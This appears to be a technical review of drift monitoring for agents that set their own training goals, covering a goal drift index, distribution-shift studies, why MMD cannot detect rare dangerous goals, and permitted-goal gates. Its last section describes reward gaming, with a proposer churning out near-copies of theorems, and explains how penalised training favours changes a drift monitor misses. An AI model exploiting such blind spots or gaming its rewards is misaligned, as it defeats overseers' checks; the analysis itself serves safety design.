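The Goal Drift Index combines four weighted terms. The semantic term is the cosine drift score described earlier, and the distributional term is the 1-Wasserstein distance, also described earlier. The lexical term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies. The structural term is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each feature's change capped at 1. An index above 0.44 counts as too much drift. The weights and the threshold come from examples that people labelled by whether they showed substantial drift.

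The semantic term can't exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.38 to the index and can't reach the alarm threshold of 0.44 alone. Two answers on unrelated subjects might have embeddings at right angles, which would add only 0.19. Doubling every structural feature adds 0.21, even if the meaning stays the same. In practice, a new subject would also change the vocabulary and the distribution of embeddings, so the index might still pass the threshold.

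The calibration set is small. *SAHOO* gives its size as six tasks in one place and 18 in another. Even 18 tasks provide only 54 observations, three from each task, for fitting four weights and a threshold. Revisions of the same answer resemble each other, so the 54 observations contain less information than 54 independent examples would.

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. The average index was 0.320 for coding, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness. All three averages are below the 0.44 threshold, but individual scores varied widely. If the truthfulness scores roughly follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 0.118, nearly a quarter were above the threshold.

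Some of the other figures conflict:

- *SAHOO* reports that 173 of the 189 tasks converged, which is 91.5%, but elsewhere gives the rate as 27.5%.
- It describes the index for mathematics as the lowest, although the one for coding is lower.
- It describes the thresholds as specific to each type of task, but lists 0.44 for all three.
- It counts 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 20 for every task, although most tasks supposedly converged much earlier.

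The threshold would not apply to self-set goals even if all the figures agreed, because a goal generator is supposed to find new subjects, whereas a revised answer should stay on its original one. *SAHOO* warns that its thresholds need recalibration for new kinds of task.

### Does distance predict lost performance?

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared the size of a shift in prompts with its effect on model performance. Their framework, LENS, uses prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They studied 192 pairs of settings that differed in time, user group or place, and measured the shift between the settings in each pair with MAUVE, which is 1 for identical distributions. For each test setting, they trained one model on prompts from a different setting and another,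 called the oracle, on prompts that included the test setting. GPT-4o then judged which model gave better answers.

| Difference between settings | Average MAUVE | Losses to the oracle | Wins over the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

When the training and test prompts came from different times, the shift and the loss rate both grew with the time between them. But across the three types of shift, a larger shift as measured by MAUVE did not always mean more harm. Prompts from different user groups were closer together than prompts from different time periods, yet losses were about twice as common. Among places, the pair of Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but an average loss rate of 77%.

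The 44% loss rate for time is also less serious than it looks, because two equally good models would each have won about 41% of those comparisons and tied on most of the rest. The training sets for these comparisons overlapped, since both included prompts from the early months, while those for different user groups and places did not. This may explain part of the difference in losses.

Thomas and colleagues also trained a small language model on each year's web text and tested it on the other years. The extra loss, compared with a model trained on the test year, grew smoothly with the gap between years and was greater when the test text came from later years. Distance can therefore be a useful warning within one kind of shift, but a threshold calibrated on one kind may be badly wrong for another.

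Measuring harm itself avoids this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's expected loss too far above its normal level. For an agent that sets its own goals, the loss could be its failure rate on a fixed set of tasks or the share of its goals that make no sense.

### One dangerous goal in a thousand

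Suppose one goal in 1,000 becomes dangerous, such as heating the oven with a towel inside, and the rest stay the same. If P is the old goal distribution and R is the distribution of dangerous goals, the new distribution is Q = 0.999P + 0.001R. Its mean embedding has moved only a thousandth of the way from P's to R's, so

MMD(P, Q) = 0.001 × MMD(P, R) ≤ 0.001 × √2 ≈ 0.0014.

The √2 applies to any kernel with values between 0 and 1, because squared MMD then can't exceed 2. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) gives the general rule that, apart from a constant factor, MMD can't exceed the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here that difference is at most 0.001, however dangerous the new goals are.

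Two samples of 200 goals from the kitchen agent's starting checkpoint typically have an MMD of about 0.066 by chance, nearly 50 times the largest effect the dangerous goals could have (0.0014). Reducing the noise to that level would take about 435,000 goals from each checkpoint. Changing the measure doesn't help much, because 82% of samples of 200 goals would contain no dangerous goals. It takes about 3,000 goals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

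If one goal in 1,000 is dangerous, the agent would practise about ten dangerous goals over a run of 10,000. Screening every goal before training is a better defence than measuring drift in a sample. A judge that catches 90% of dangerous goals and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about nine dangerous goals and 500 harmless ones. A person could read all the flagged goals, but the judge would still miss about one dangerous goal.

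*SAHOO*'s results show that more common faults can also occur when the drift score is low. The average drift score for truthfulness tasks was below the threshold, but the revised answers broke explicit rules 170 times, including 91 fabrications. High drift can also be harmless, since shift Y may only mean that the agent has mastered cutting.

### Closeness, permitted goals and effects on behaviour

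Requiring goals to stay close to a reference set takes little work, because nobody has to list what is allowed. But it penalises useful new goals as much as harmful ones, and it allows dangerous goals if they are rare.

A rule about which kinds of goal are permitted can apply to each goal separately. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule like this in a self-play system. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. A gate admits the task to the training data only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% under all three reward combinations tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested, including two that rewarded the solver only for correct answers.

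Without the gate, the training data filled with programs whose output could vary, so the solver learned little even when rewarded for correct answers. In a simpler programming language where every program has one definite output, a solver with the same reward and no gate stayed near its starting accuracy. The gate therefore seems to work by guaranteeing that each task has a stable answer.

Checking whether a goal is of a permitted kind is much easier than checking whether it is safe or useful. A list of permitted kitchen goals could include cutting, cooking and tidying, and both shift X and shift Y would satisfy it completely. The list would also exclude washing up until someone added it. A goal of a permitted kind can still be dangerous, since heating a towel in the oven might pass as cooking.

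Testing the agent's behaviour comes closest to measuring what matters, but it can give a late warning. Pu and colleagues loosened their gate in steps, using a solver that was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers. When the gate admitted 5% of the tasks that failed its check, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on separate test questions held up until the gate admitted far more of the failed tasks, so a designer who watched only the test score would have missed the early sign.

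*CompassPlay* applies a behavioural standard to each task by estimating how much the task would help the solver with a reference set. It calculates the gradient g of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the task, which gives the direction in which training would change the solver's parameters. It calculates the same thing for the reference set, g_ref. A small training step of size η lowers the loss on the reference set by approximately

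η (g · g_ref).

The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The reward is positive if training on the task should help with the reference set, and zero if the task's gradient is at right angles to g_ref.

In CompassPlay's coding experiments, the proposer generated Python problems and never saw the reference set of 32 mathematics problems. The solver averaged 50.4% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.7% under AZR, a self-play method whose proposer reward depends only on difficulty. Tasks can therefore differ greatly in subject from a reference set and still help with that subject, a benefit that closeness to the reference set would not measure. The evidence for the size of the benefit is weaker, because the 2.7-point gain is about the same as the standard deviation between CompassPlay's three seeds, and a single run that trained only the solver's objective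 reached 48.0%.

Progress on 32 mathematics problems is also no evidence about untested behaviour. Rules about permitted goals make sense as a filter before training, and behavioural tests make sense for deciding whether to stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Closeness is better suited to deciding when someone should read the goals, because it can respond to changes that the rules and tests don't cover.

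### When a drift measure becomes a training penalty

A designer might try to limit drift by subtracting a distance from the goal generator's reward. The distance then stops being an independent check, as happened with R-Diverse's code embeddings. Training also favours changes that barely affect the distance. In the kitchen example, rewording all the cutting goals gives a squared MMD of 0.082, while reversing all the tidying goals gives 0.002. A penalty based on squared MMD would therefore discourage the harmless rewording dozens of times more strongly than the real change in goals.

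The same penalty would favour scattered changes. Moving 30% of the goals from cutting to one remote new kind gives a squared MMD of 0.18. Splitting that 30% equally among ten remote new kinds, all unlike each other, gives only 0.099, although the same number of goals have changed. Each new kind would also be rarer and so harder to find in a sample.

Rewarding similarity to a reference can encourage copying. In *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiments, the proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and earns a reward for writing another whose proofs would train the solver in a similar direction. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, and many changed only the names. When the proposer was rewarded for difficulty instead, fewer than 1% were copies by the 40th round.

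Multiplying the reward by the share of wording that differs from the original theorem kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. In one run of each method, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems with this change and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Rewarding different wording alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the similarity reward was still helping.

Copying was not reported as a problem in the coding experiments, where the proposer never saw the reference problems. Showing a generator the reference set while rewarding it for similarity is therefore risky. R-Few also shows its challenger human-written examples, but its questions stayed varied, so examples in the prompt do not always lead to copying.

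If a penalty is necessary, it can apply only to drift beyond a margin, for example as max(0, D − θ), where D is the measured drift and θ is the margin. The generator can then explore freely within the margin, but once it reaches the limit, training will still favour changes that the measure does not detect. If the penalty uses sentence embeddings, the goals' success tests can provide a separate check.
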